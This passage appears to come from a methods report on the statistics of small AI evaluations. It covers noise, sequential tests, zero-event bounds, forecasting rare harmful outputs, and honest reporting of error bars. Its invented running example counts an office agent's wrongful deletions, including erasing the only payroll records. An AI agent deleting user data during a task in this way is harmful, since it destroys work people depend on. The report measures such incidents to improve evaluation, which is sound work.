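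Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) appear to find the opposite in *Many Steps into One*. They study agents that store solutions for reuse and test them on questions that require several linked facts. In one check, the model Qwen3-8B answered 600 questions, ten from each of 60 templates, with three decoding seeds. Accuracy was between 30% and 37%, and its standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.44 percentage points. The 95% interval from resampling the templates extended 9 to 10 points either way.

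Zhou and colleagues call this a difference of two orders of magnitude. That is right for the variances, but the standard deviations differ by a factor of about eleven. Three seeds, like three runs, give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, but another of their figures supports this estimate. Changing the seed changed whether the answer was correct on only 2.4% of questions, or about 14 of 600, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points.

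Both findings can hold because they describe different quantities. Zhou and colleagues measured one model's accuracy, which reflects all the variation in difficulty between templates. Wang measured differences between two models on the same questions, where most of that variation cancels.

Pairing two models on the same tasks can make prediction noise larger than data noise, even when data noise is larger for each model alone. Suppose that two models each solve half of a set of tasks, with a variance of 0.20 between tasks (data noise) and 0.05 between repeated attempts (prediction noise). For one model alone, data noise has four times the variance of prediction noise. If the two models' pass rates have a correlation of 0.95 across tasks, the data variance of their difference is only 2 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.02. The attempts are independent, so the prediction variances add up to 0.10, five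 times the data variance.

The number of runs needed also depends on the type of task. In the check by Zhou and colleagues, the model chose one link between facts at a time, and its answers were very stable. But DeepSWE-preview had mixed results over five attempts on more than a third of its programming tasks. Evaluators should therefore measure both kinds of noise on the benchmark they are using, which takes at least two runs of each method.

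Lowering the temperature is no substitute for repeated runs. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise (from sampling different answers to the same question) dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise (from the choice of questions) dominated at 0.2, with about the same total. Miller illustrates why with true-or-false questions whose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its pass rate was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. The prediction noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs can average out prediction noise but can't reduce the variance between questions.

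### Getting more from each run

Partial progress often contains information that a pass-or-fail result discards. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. A hundred full attempts will usually produce no successes. The evaluator could instead test each stage 100 times, starting the second from saved states in which the agent has passed the first. Multiplying the two pass rates then gives an estimate with less than a ninth of the variance. But this estimate is too low if agents can also complete the task by a route that skips the first stage. A method that gets further on average doesn't necessarily finish more often, so evaluators should report partial progress as a separate result.

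Twelve runs of double length can replace 24 unless an early decision determines the agent's behaviour for a whole run. This halves the number of setups but not the total number of steps. Tasks with more opportunities for incidents save more. At a base rate of 6 incidents per run instead of 2, detecting a halving of the rate takes 8 runs instead of 24, though the result then applies to tasks of that kind.

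Evaluators can also pool evidence from several small comparisons. Suppose the engineers test method B on eight kinds of office work, with three runs per method on each, and it halves the expected total from 6 incidents to 3 each time. Each comparison alone has 9% power. Pooling all eight raises the base model's expected total to 48 incidents and the power to nearly 80%.

Adding up the counts assumes that method B has the same proportional effect on every kind of work. A *hierarchical model* instead treats the eight effects as draws from a common distribution, and uses all the data to estimate their average and how much they vary. It also moves each estimate towards the average, with the noisiest moving furthest. If the true effects vary a lot, more runs on the same eight kinds of work will help little, so the engineers need to test more kinds.

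The same model can pool evidence from many methods. The logarithm of method B's observed rate ratio is −1.79, with a squared standard error of 1.17. Suppose that many earlier remedies had true effects averaging zero on this scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (variance 0.25). The model then gives method B's own result a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 1.17) = 0.18. The estimate moves to −0.32, a reduction of 27% instead of 83%. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that method B resembles those earlier remedies.

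### Adding runs until a result appears

If three runs give p = 0.125, adding three more at a time and retesting until p falls below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate, because each test can produce a significant result by chance. For normally distributed scores with a known standard deviation, the rate is 5% with one test, 14% with five equally spaced tests and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of tests, two equal methods will eventually show a significant difference.

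The simplest remedy is to choose the number of runs beforehand and test once, but planning two tests is almost as simple. The engineers could decide to claim a difference only if p < 0.025, test after 15 runs of each method, and test again after 30 if the first test doesn't reach that threshold. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. If method B really halves a rate of 2 incidents per run, they can stop after 15 runs about half the time. This plan then uses an average of between 22 and 23 runs per method, slightly fewer than the 24 used in the single test, and its power is at least as high.

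Some tests allow an evaluator to check the results after every run. Zhou and colleagues use one to decide when an agent may rely on a stored solution. The test works like a series of bets that would be fair or unfavourable if the solution were useless. By *Ville's inequality*, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. The evaluator can therefore check the winnings at any time and stop when they reach 40 units.

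For incidents, the engineers could bet that method B halves the rate. With equal exposure, each incident would then have a 2/3 chance of coming from the base model and a 1/3 chance of coming from method B, compared with 1/2 each if the methods are equal. Dividing these probabilities by 1/2 gives the factors for the bet, so each base-model incident multiplies the winnings by 4/3 and each method B incident multiplies them by 2/3. If the engineers claim an improvement only when the winnings reach 40, the chance of a false claim is at most 2.5%, as in one direction of a two-sided 5% test. Six incidents for the base model and one for method B give (4/3)⁶ × 2/3 = 3.7, so the engineers would have to continue. Even with no incidents for method B, they would need 13 for the base model, compared with 6 in a single planned test. The guarantee also requires independent incidents, since one cluster of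 base-model incidents could greatly inflate the winnings.

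## When does one event, or none, still tell us something?

A single verified event shows that a system can do something, but it takes dozens of events to show that it does so more often than another system. A count of zero only puts an upper limit on the rate, and after three runs that limit is high.

### Can it happen, or does it happen more often?

Mathematics is a clean example because a computer can check a proof. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A solution counted only if the model proved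 or disproved the statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check step by step.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's rate with that of any one of the others gives p = 0.5. Looking at all five models together doesn't change much, because if each solution were equally likely to come from any of them, both would come from the same model one time in five.

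Each solution is close to conclusive evidence of ability. Nobody had published a solution before the test, so GPT-6 Astra could not have memorised one, and a model doesn't produce a valid Lean proof by accident. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier AI results in mathematics as an "existence proof". Similarly, Claude Mythos Preview's first completed attack on AISI's simulated network showed that a model could complete the attack, whatever its success rate.

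Failures don't weaken a claim of this kind. The two proofs would be just as valid if GPT-6 Astra had failed on 6,600 other problems instead of 66. A success rate, however, depends on the number of failures, which AI companies often don't publish. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announcements that omit this number "a numerator without a denominator".

A single event is informative only if it really happened. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found published solutions that Bloom's website didn't list. Lean rules out an invalid proof, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

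Reported incidents in agent runs rarely come with proof. If a language model grades the transcripts and wrongly reports an incident in 1% of clean runs, it has a 63% chance of making at least one false report in 100 clean runs. Engineers should check a lone incident against the transcript and the files before concluding that the agent is capable of it.

### What repeated attempts add

Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. The table includes the solutions from the benchmark run.

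| Problem | Solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The extra attempts show that GPT-6 Astra can solve three more of the problems. They also show that its two benchmark solutions were not luck, since all ten of its attempts at Problems 74 and 126 succeeded, each for less than $300. The exact 95% intervals for its success rates are 54% to 100% on Problem 74 and 40% to 100% on Problem 126, so a repeat of the benchmark run would probably solve both again.

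It solved Problem 1 in the benchmark run too, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that solution because it cost $405, which was over the spending limit. (Their software had tracked spending at another model's lower prices, so it didn't stop the attempt in time.) With so few solutions, enforcing the limit changes the score from 3 to 2.

None of this shows how the other models compare, because each had only one attempt at each problem. We could learn more by running GPT-5.6 Sol on Problem 74 a few more times. GPT-6 Astra solved that problem in all five of its attempts, not counting the benchmark run, which is excluded because it drew attention to the problem. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed three new attempts, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.036, though only for Problem 74.

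GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems without solving any, but that didn't mean the problems were out of reach. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, including 12 that GPT-6 Astra had not solved in any of these attempts. Many of the 17 were solved in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

### What zero incidents can show

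Suppose that method B in the invented office agent example had caused no incidents in its three runs. If its expected total is μ, the Poisson probability of no incidents is e^(−μ). The 95% upper bound is the value of μ at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ = −ln 0.05 = 2.996 ≈ 3

If no incidents occur in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/n per run. This is the *rule of three*. For three runs, the bound is about one incident per run.

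The bound on the total is 3 rather than the earlier 3.69 because it is one-sided, which suits the question of how high the rate could be.

For pass-or-fail runs with failure probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs, the bound is 63%. When n is large, p is small and ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is again about 3/n. This approximation works well from about 30 runs, but for three runs it gives a useless 100%.

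| Runs without an incident | Upper bound on incidents per run | Upper bound on share of runs with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.10% |

Three clean runs can't support a claim that an agent is safe. An agent that causes an incident in one run out of five would still have three clean runs 51% of the time, and a company that ran it 1,000 times a week would have incidents in about 200 of those runs. A claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 has an incident would require about 3,000 clean runs.

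Early drug trials face the same limit. *Angiopoietin-like 3-derivative LNA043 for cartilage regeneration in osteoarthritis* describes a trial that gave each dose to three patients. A side effect had to occur in at least 34% of patients to have a 70% chance of appearing in at least one of the three, and in 42% to have an 80% chance. A 95% chance would require the 63% rate calculated above.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, and how many patients it followed for how long. Missed incidents and clustering both raise the upper bound. If the engineers' monitoring catches only half of all incidents, three runs with none detected give an upper bound of two incidents per run, which is the rate observed for the base model. If incidents instead come in clusters that average three incidents each, three clean runs give an upper bound of one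 cluster per run, or three incidents per run.

The same calculation applies to the models that solved none of the 68 Erdős problems. If the problems were a random sample of similar ones, the upper bound on each model's success rate would be 4.3%, which is higher than the 2.9% that GPT-6 Astra achieved.

### Forecasting failures that tests miss

A test can contain useful information about failures even if none occurred, because some answers come closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this with the *elicitation probability* of a query, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look harmless if the evaluator samples one answer, but it is much riskier than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

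Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among a large number of future queries. They convert each test query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it.

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

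Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little practical difference. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores did so 72% of the time.

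The forecast assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues beyond the tested range. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how a rare kind of query can make the forecast wrong even when the distribution stays the same. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would usually include none of them, while a deployment of 891 would usually include at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

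They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as unwanted if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This is a serious failure, although the eleven results are not independent because the prompts came from the same collection. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but they tested language models of at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

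Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

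Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model so that harmful answers became common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5 in the altered model and 0.0001 in the original, each occurrence counts as 0.0002. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri report savings of up to 30 times with a related method, but they tested it on a single small model.

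Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst case among new queries. However, they used 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the rewordings at random between the test and the simulated deployment. Nearly every request therefore appeared in both, so the experiment could not show whether the forecast works for new kinds of request.

These experiments used single questions and answers, or short tasks in a simple simulated grid. Three long agent runs are far too few for the method, since the smallest test by Jones and colleagues had 100 queries.

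### Finding no difference is not finding equality

Halsey notes in *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025) that a non-significant result, such as p = 0.75 for method A against the base model, is not evidence of no effect. Even if both had 6 incidents, giving p = 1, the 90% interval for the ratio of their rates would run from 0.32 to 3.1, so one could still have three times the rate of the other.

To test equality, the engineers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept, which is called the *equivalence margin*. They might treat two methods as equivalent if the ratio of their rates lies between 0.8 and 1.25. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a true ratio of 0.8 or less and the other against a true ratio of 1.25 or more. Both tests succeed only if the whole 90% interval for the ratio lies inside the margin. Method A's interval, from 0.18 to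 2.3, is much too wide.

If the methods really are equal and each has N expected incidents, the logarithm of the observed ratio has a standard error of about √(2/N). For an 80% chance of passing both tests, the logarithm of 1.25 must be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors. Solving for N gives

N ≈ 2 × (2.93 / ln 1.25)² ≈ 344

At 2 incidents per run, that takes 172 runs of each method. With a looser margin that allows either rate to be up to double the other, 18 runs of each are enough. If the engineers only need to show that a cheaper method is at most 25% worse, they can drop one of the two tests and need about 124 runs of each.

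### Acting before the rate is known

Suppose method B's single incident was deleting the company's only copy of its payroll records, and the base model never did anything comparable. One severe incident against none gives p = 1, but the engineers still have to decide whether to release method B now or test it further. Let q be the probability that method B has a fault that causes such deletions. Suppose also that further testing means a loss of 1 unit and would reveal the fault, while releasing a faulty method means a loss of 50.

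| Decision | Cost if method B has the fault | Cost if it does not | Expected cost at q = 10% | Expected cost at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Test further | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Further testing is cheaper on average whenever 50q is more than 1, so any probability of a fault above 2% is enough to justify it. The p-value can't replace this calculation, because it leaves out the costs of the two mistakes and what the engineers knew beforehand.

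Clinical trials use similar precautions. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, a trial plan for a multiple sclerosis treatment, sets 4% as the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events. The investigators must consider stopping once the probability that the true rate exceeds 4%, calculated from a uniform prior, reaches 90%. Two events among 13 to 27 patients are enough. A treatment with a true rate of exactly 4% would trigger this alert by the 27th patient about 29% of the time, so the investigators accept frequent false alarms in exchange for an early warning.

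A uniform prior would be a poor choice for three runs. It gives a 96% probability to rates above 4% before any data, and three clean runs lower this only to 85%. The engineers would need a prior based on earlier methods to learn much about method B from the alert.

False alarms also add up when engineers test many methods. Suppose that 10 of 100 methods have a serious fault, and that three runs produce a severe incident for 60% of the faulty methods and 20% of the others. If the engineers hold back every method with such an incident for more testing, they will hold back 6 faulty methods and 18 sound ones. If the extra testing costs 1 unit per method and releasing a faulty method costs 50, they will spend 24 units to prevent losses of 300. If releasing a faulty method costs only 3 units, they will spend 24 units to prevent losses of 18.

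The engineers should consider the benefits lost by holding back method B. While they investigate it, the company continues to use the base model, which had six incidents in three runs.

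## How should a result from two or three runs be reported?

The engineers in the invented example could announce that "method B reduces wrongful deletions by 83%", but readers would not learn that the figure rests on seven incidents. A sounder version would read:

> In three equally long runs each, the base model had 3, 1 and 2 incidents, and method B had 0, 1 and 0. Method B's rate was 0.17 times the base model's (exact 95% interval 0.004 to 1.4, assuming independent incidents). These runs are compatible with method B preventing nearly all incidents, having no effect, or increasing them by up to 37%.

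The counts come first because readers can recalculate everything else from them. The independence assumption appears next to the interval because clustered incidents would make the real uncertainty larger. The last sentence is for readers who would otherwise remember only the 0.17.

Jarmak recommends also stating which differences a comparison could have detected. If the base model's true rate is 2 incidents per run, its expected total over three runs is 6. When the other method has no incidents, the exact test gives a significant result only if the base model has at least 6. A Poisson count with a mean of 6 reaches 6 only 55% of the time, so the engineers would have missed a method that prevented every incident almost half the time.

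### What to disclose

| Disclosure | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Each run's count | Runs with 6, 0 and 0 incidents suggest a cluster, and runs with 3, 1 and 2 don't, although the totals are equal |
| Exposure | Two incidents in 20 steps imply a much higher rate than two in 2,000 |
| Number of runs and number of tasks | One run of 30 tasks supports a broader claim than ten runs of 3 tasks |
| Model version, provider and dates | A provider may update a model without changing its name |
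| Temperature, other decoding settings and seeds | These settings can change the score, and repeating a seed can make runs look more stable than they are |
| Surrounding program, tools and limits | Retries and longer time limits give an agent more chances to succeed or to cause incidents |
| Failed, repeated and excluded runs | Leaving out one bad run can change the conclusion |
| How events were judged | A grader that misses half of all incidents halves the count |
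| What the evaluators planned | A comparison that they chose after seeing the data is more likely to be a chance finding |

Most of these items also appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide says evaluators should record the provider as well as the model, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It also calls it best practice to preregister, that is, to write down and approve the planned experiments before starting work on the model. If a provider offers no fixed model version, Jarmak suggests saying so.

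For agents, *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds environment versions, all retries and any human intervention to the list of what to report. It also warns against picking out the best run.

Excluded runs need particular care when there are only three. Suppose method B had a fourth run that crashed halfway, after two incidents, and the engineers left it out. Including that run gives method B 3 incidents in 3.5 runs, or 0.86 per run, and lowers the reduction from 83% to 57%. The omission would be especially misleading if the agent had crashed because it deleted a file it needed.

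A full disclosure can still be short. With invented details, the engineers' note might read:

> The engineers ran each method three times between 2 and 4 June, in alternating order. Each run had 200 steps and started from a fresh copy of the same files. All runs used the same model version at temperature 0.7, with different seeds. A server fault stopped one run of method A after 12 steps, before any incident, and a new run replaced it. Two people counted the incidents in every transcript without knowing which method had produced it. Before the first run, the engineers planned to compare each method with the base model using the exact test. They tried no other remedies.

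### Sentences for four kinds of result

The examples below follow the same pattern as the sound version above. Methods C and D are further inventions, again with three runs each.

**A difference of one or two events.**

> Method A had 4 incidents and the base model had 6. The ratio of the rates was 0.67 (exact 95% interval 0.14 to 2.8, assuming independent incidents). These runs do not show whether method A lowers the rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged.

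Writing that method A "made no difference" would be wrong, because the interval includes large differences in both directions. Writing "a trend towards fewer incidents" would be just as wrong, because it implies that more runs would confirm the reduction.

**No events.**

> Method C had no incidents in three runs. If incidents are independent and the monitoring catches all of them, the rate could still be as high as about 1 per run (one-sided 95% limit).

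"Method C is safe" and "method C eliminates incidents" both claim far more than three runs can support.

**A large difference.**

> The base model had 9, 7 and 8 incidents, and method D had 2, 1 and 2. Method D's rate was 0.21 times the base model's (exact 95% interval 0.06 to 0.56, assuming independent incidents). A permutation test of whole runs, which does not assume this, gives p = 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs per method.

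Here the engineers can say that method D probably reduces incidents, by somewhere between 44% and 94%. They can include the permutation test to remind readers that the 29 incidents came from only six runs.

**A ranking that the data can't support.**

> Method B had 1 incident, method A had 4 and the base model had 6. No pair differs significantly, so these totals do not establish a ranking.

Sorting a table from best to worst suggests a ranking, even if the engineers write that the results don't support one. They can avoid this by listing the methods in a fixed order, such as the order in which they developed them. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents compile knowledge about fruit fly genes, similarly describes small differences between models only as patterns in the estimates and draws firmer conclusions only from large gaps.

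### What "±" stands for

A table could correctly summarize the base model's counts of 3, 1 and 2 as "2 ± 1", "2 ± 0.58" or "2 ± 2.5".

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √((1 + 1 + 0)/2) | 2 ± 1 | How far single runs typically fall from the average |
| Standard error | 1/√3 | 2 ± 0.58 | How far an average of three runs typically falls from the true rate |
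| 95% interval, t-distribution | 4.30 × 0.58 | 2 ± 2.5 | A range for the true rate, if counts are roughly normal |
| 95% interval, Poisson | 2.20/3 to 13.06/3 | 0.7 to 4.4 | A range for the true rate, if incidents are independent |

Without a label, a reader can't tell whether the uncertainty is small or more than four times as large. The t-interval also extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate, so the Poisson interval is better for these counts.

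AI companies often don't say what their error bars show. Arawjo gives several examples in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Scale AI prints averages with an unexplained "±", and its full leaderboard calls the figure only a "range". Anthropic writes that it computed error bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems", but doesn't say whether they show standard errors or intervals. Arawjo found only one organisation, the evaluator METR, using clearly labelled 95% intervals, though it drew them so faintly that they are hard to see.

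Arawjo objects to bars of one standard error because they contain the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers assume they almost certainly contain it. Arawjo suggests doubling the bars as a rough correction, but notes that the standard error is a poor guide to the confidence interval in samples below 30. With three normally distributed scores, bars of one estimated standard error contain the true value only 58% of the time. Doubling them raises this to 82%, and reaching 95% takes bars of 4.3 standard errors.

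The label should also identify which variation the bars include. FlyAOC's intervals reflect which genes were sampled but, as the paper notes, not how much repeated runs would vary. The label should also specify whether the result applies only to the tasks tested or to all tasks of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. NIST's comparison of 22 models included pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so readers could draw opposite conclusions about such a pair from an unlabeled "±".

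When each task has several attempts, the report should also state which measure each score uses. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k do. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, independent of the other attempts, its expected score is 50% for one attempt, 87.5% for pass@3 and 12.5% for pass^3. If a table mixes these measures, one agent could rank above another that is equally good.

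### When to show only the points

A chart of three runs should always show the three results as separate points, because they take no more space than an error bar and contain more information. For counts, the evaluator can add a Poisson interval if independence is plausible. For continuous scores, the points are often better alone, because the standard deviation can't be estimated precisely from three runs.

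For example, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on the expense claim task in SaaS-Bench. The average is 0.53, with a 95% t-interval from −0.41 to 1.47. That interval covers every possible score, since scores range from 0 to 1, and no run came close to the average. Plotting the three scores individually shows that two runs went well and one failed.

With two runs, a report should show the individual points without an interval unless the evaluator knows the standard deviation from earlier runs. Any interval needs a note saying where the standard deviation came from.

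When an interval is worth showing, the way it is drawn affects how people read it. Arawjo's post cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), who argue that bar charts with error bars make values inside the bar seem more likely than values just above it. Readers also tend to treat values within the error bar as possible and values beyond it as impossible. *Gradient plots*, which fade out beyond the 95% interval, led to more accurate judgements. Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. The fading makes the cutoff look less absolute, but a gradient calculated from three runs is no more reliable than the interval it is based on.

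### Many methods, one winner

Each extra comparison is another chance for a false finding. If m methods have no effect, and each has an independent 5% chance of a significant result, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95^m

Comparisons of several methods with the same base model are correlated, because unusually unlucky base runs make every method look better. This lowers the chance of at least one false finding but makes false findings tend to occur together. The last column assumes that averages are normally distributed and that every method and the base model have the same number of runs.

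| Methods without effect | Chance of a false finding, independent comparisons | Chance of a false finding, shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 13% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% |

The exact test raises fewer false alarms than this at small counts, but it doesn't protect readers who look only at percentages. Suppose five useless methods and the base model all have an expected total of 6 incidents. The lowest of the five totals will average 3.3, so the apparent winner will typically seem to prevent about 45% of incidents. There is a 56% chance that at least one of the five will have 3 or fewer incidents.

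If the engineers publish only the winning method, readers can't tell how much of its lead came from selection. They should therefore report how many methods they tried, including those they abandoned. They should also report how many definitions of an incident they tried, because keeping only the one with the clearest result can produce false findings too.

The best remedy is for the engineers to run both the winner and the base model again and estimate the winner's effect only from the fresh runs, because bad luck in the original base runs may have helped the winner stand out. The International Network's guide applies the same principle to prompts. It says evaluators should adjust them on one set of test items and report results from another, and it calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

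### A Holm correction, step by step

When new runs are too expensive, a correction can keep the chance of any false finding at 5% or below. The simplest is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, m. The *Holm correction* gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many differences. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Results count as significant only if they come before the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

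Suppose that five methods have the following p-values against the base model.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | Yes | 0.020 |
| 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes | 0.048 |
| 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No, stop here | 0.060 |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No | 0.060 |
| 0.400 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | No | 0.400 |

Four methods would pass without a correction, two pass with Holm, and one would pass with Bonferroni. Holm's method multiplies each p-value, from smallest to largest, by the number of comparisons remaining, then raises any result that is lower than the one in the row above to match it. Readers can compare these adjusted p-values directly with 0.05.

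The guarantee holds because the first method that Holm wrongly accepts must have a p-value of at most 0.05/m₀, where m₀ is the number of methods with no effect. All m₀ are still in the list at that point, so the threshold can't be higher. The chance that any of them gets a p-value that low is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀ = 5%, however the comparisons depend on each other.

In the invented example, the p-values are 0.125 for method B against the base model, 0.375 for method A against method B, and 0.75 for method A against the base model. After Holm correction, they are 0.375, 0.75 and 0.75. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be 0.01 or lower to be significant, so a method with no incidents would need the base model to have at least 8, instead of the 6 needed for a single comparison.

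Arawjo warns that corrections such as Bonferroni can be too strict when methods are tested on the same items, because their results are then strongly correlated. The evalstats package instead widens the intervals for all pairs of methods jointly, and groups methods it can't distinguish into *rank bands*. Reporting that "B, A and the base model are in the same band" is more useful to a reader who wants a ranking than listing a first, second and third place that chance could have produced.

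### A fixed threshold or an estimate?

Some evaluators report whether p is below 0.05, and others report an estimate with an interval and don't say whether the result is significant. Evaluators who set a threshold beforehand can't lower the standard after seeing a result they like. Over many comparisons, they also know how often useless methods will pass. A company that tests a new prompt every week needs a rule like this, because its staff can't debate every interval.

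The main argument against thresholds is that tiny differences in the data can lead to opposite conclusions. Six incidents against none gives p = 0.031, and five against none gives p = 0.063. The respective 95% intervals for the ratio of the rates are 0 to 0.85 and 0 to 1.09, so the two results give almost the same information about the ratio. The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values also advises against basing a conclusion or decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

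Arawjo prefers estimates, and evalstats puts intervals and effect sizes first. It still offers p-values because many researchers and publications expect them. But many readers will just check whether the interval for a ratio includes 1, which repeats the significance test. Intervals also don't protect against selection, since the most impressive of ten intervals misleads in the same way as the lowest of ten p-values.

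Someone deciding whether to adopt a method usually needs to know whether its effect is large enough, and they can't tell that from a p-value. Suppose a new method costs more to run and is worth using only if it prevents at least 20% of incidents, meaning its incident rate is at most 0.8 times the base model's.

| Incidents, base model and new method | p | 95% interval for the ratio | Worth the cost? |
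|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.004 to 1.4 | Unclear |
| 24 and 5 | 0.0005 | 0.06 to 0.56 | Yes, if incidents are independent |
| 492 and 424 | 0.027 | 0.76 to 0.98 | Unclear, and the best estimate is too small |

If we reported only which results are significant, the third method would look like a better choice than the first, because only the third result is significant. But the third method might prevent only 2% of incidents, and the first might prevent nearly all of them.

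Evaluators should therefore report estimates with intervals as the main result, and add a threshold if they had a decision rule before they saw the data. In that case, they should report the exact p-value along with the rule, so that readers who weigh the possible errors differently can apply their own rule.

### How often do papers report uncertainty?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". A paper with error bars and no test could count, so the share that ran a test may be lower than 16%. Researchers often cite the figure as the share that used statistical tests. Bean and colleagues also shorten the description to "any statistical testing" later in the paper, and Arawjo's post repeats the shorter version.

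The papers came from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search found 2,189 candidates, a language model reduced them to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445. Two reviewers independently checked 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the 16% is approximate. It also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, excludes unreviewed releases from AI companies, and doesn't measure whether the statistics were correct.

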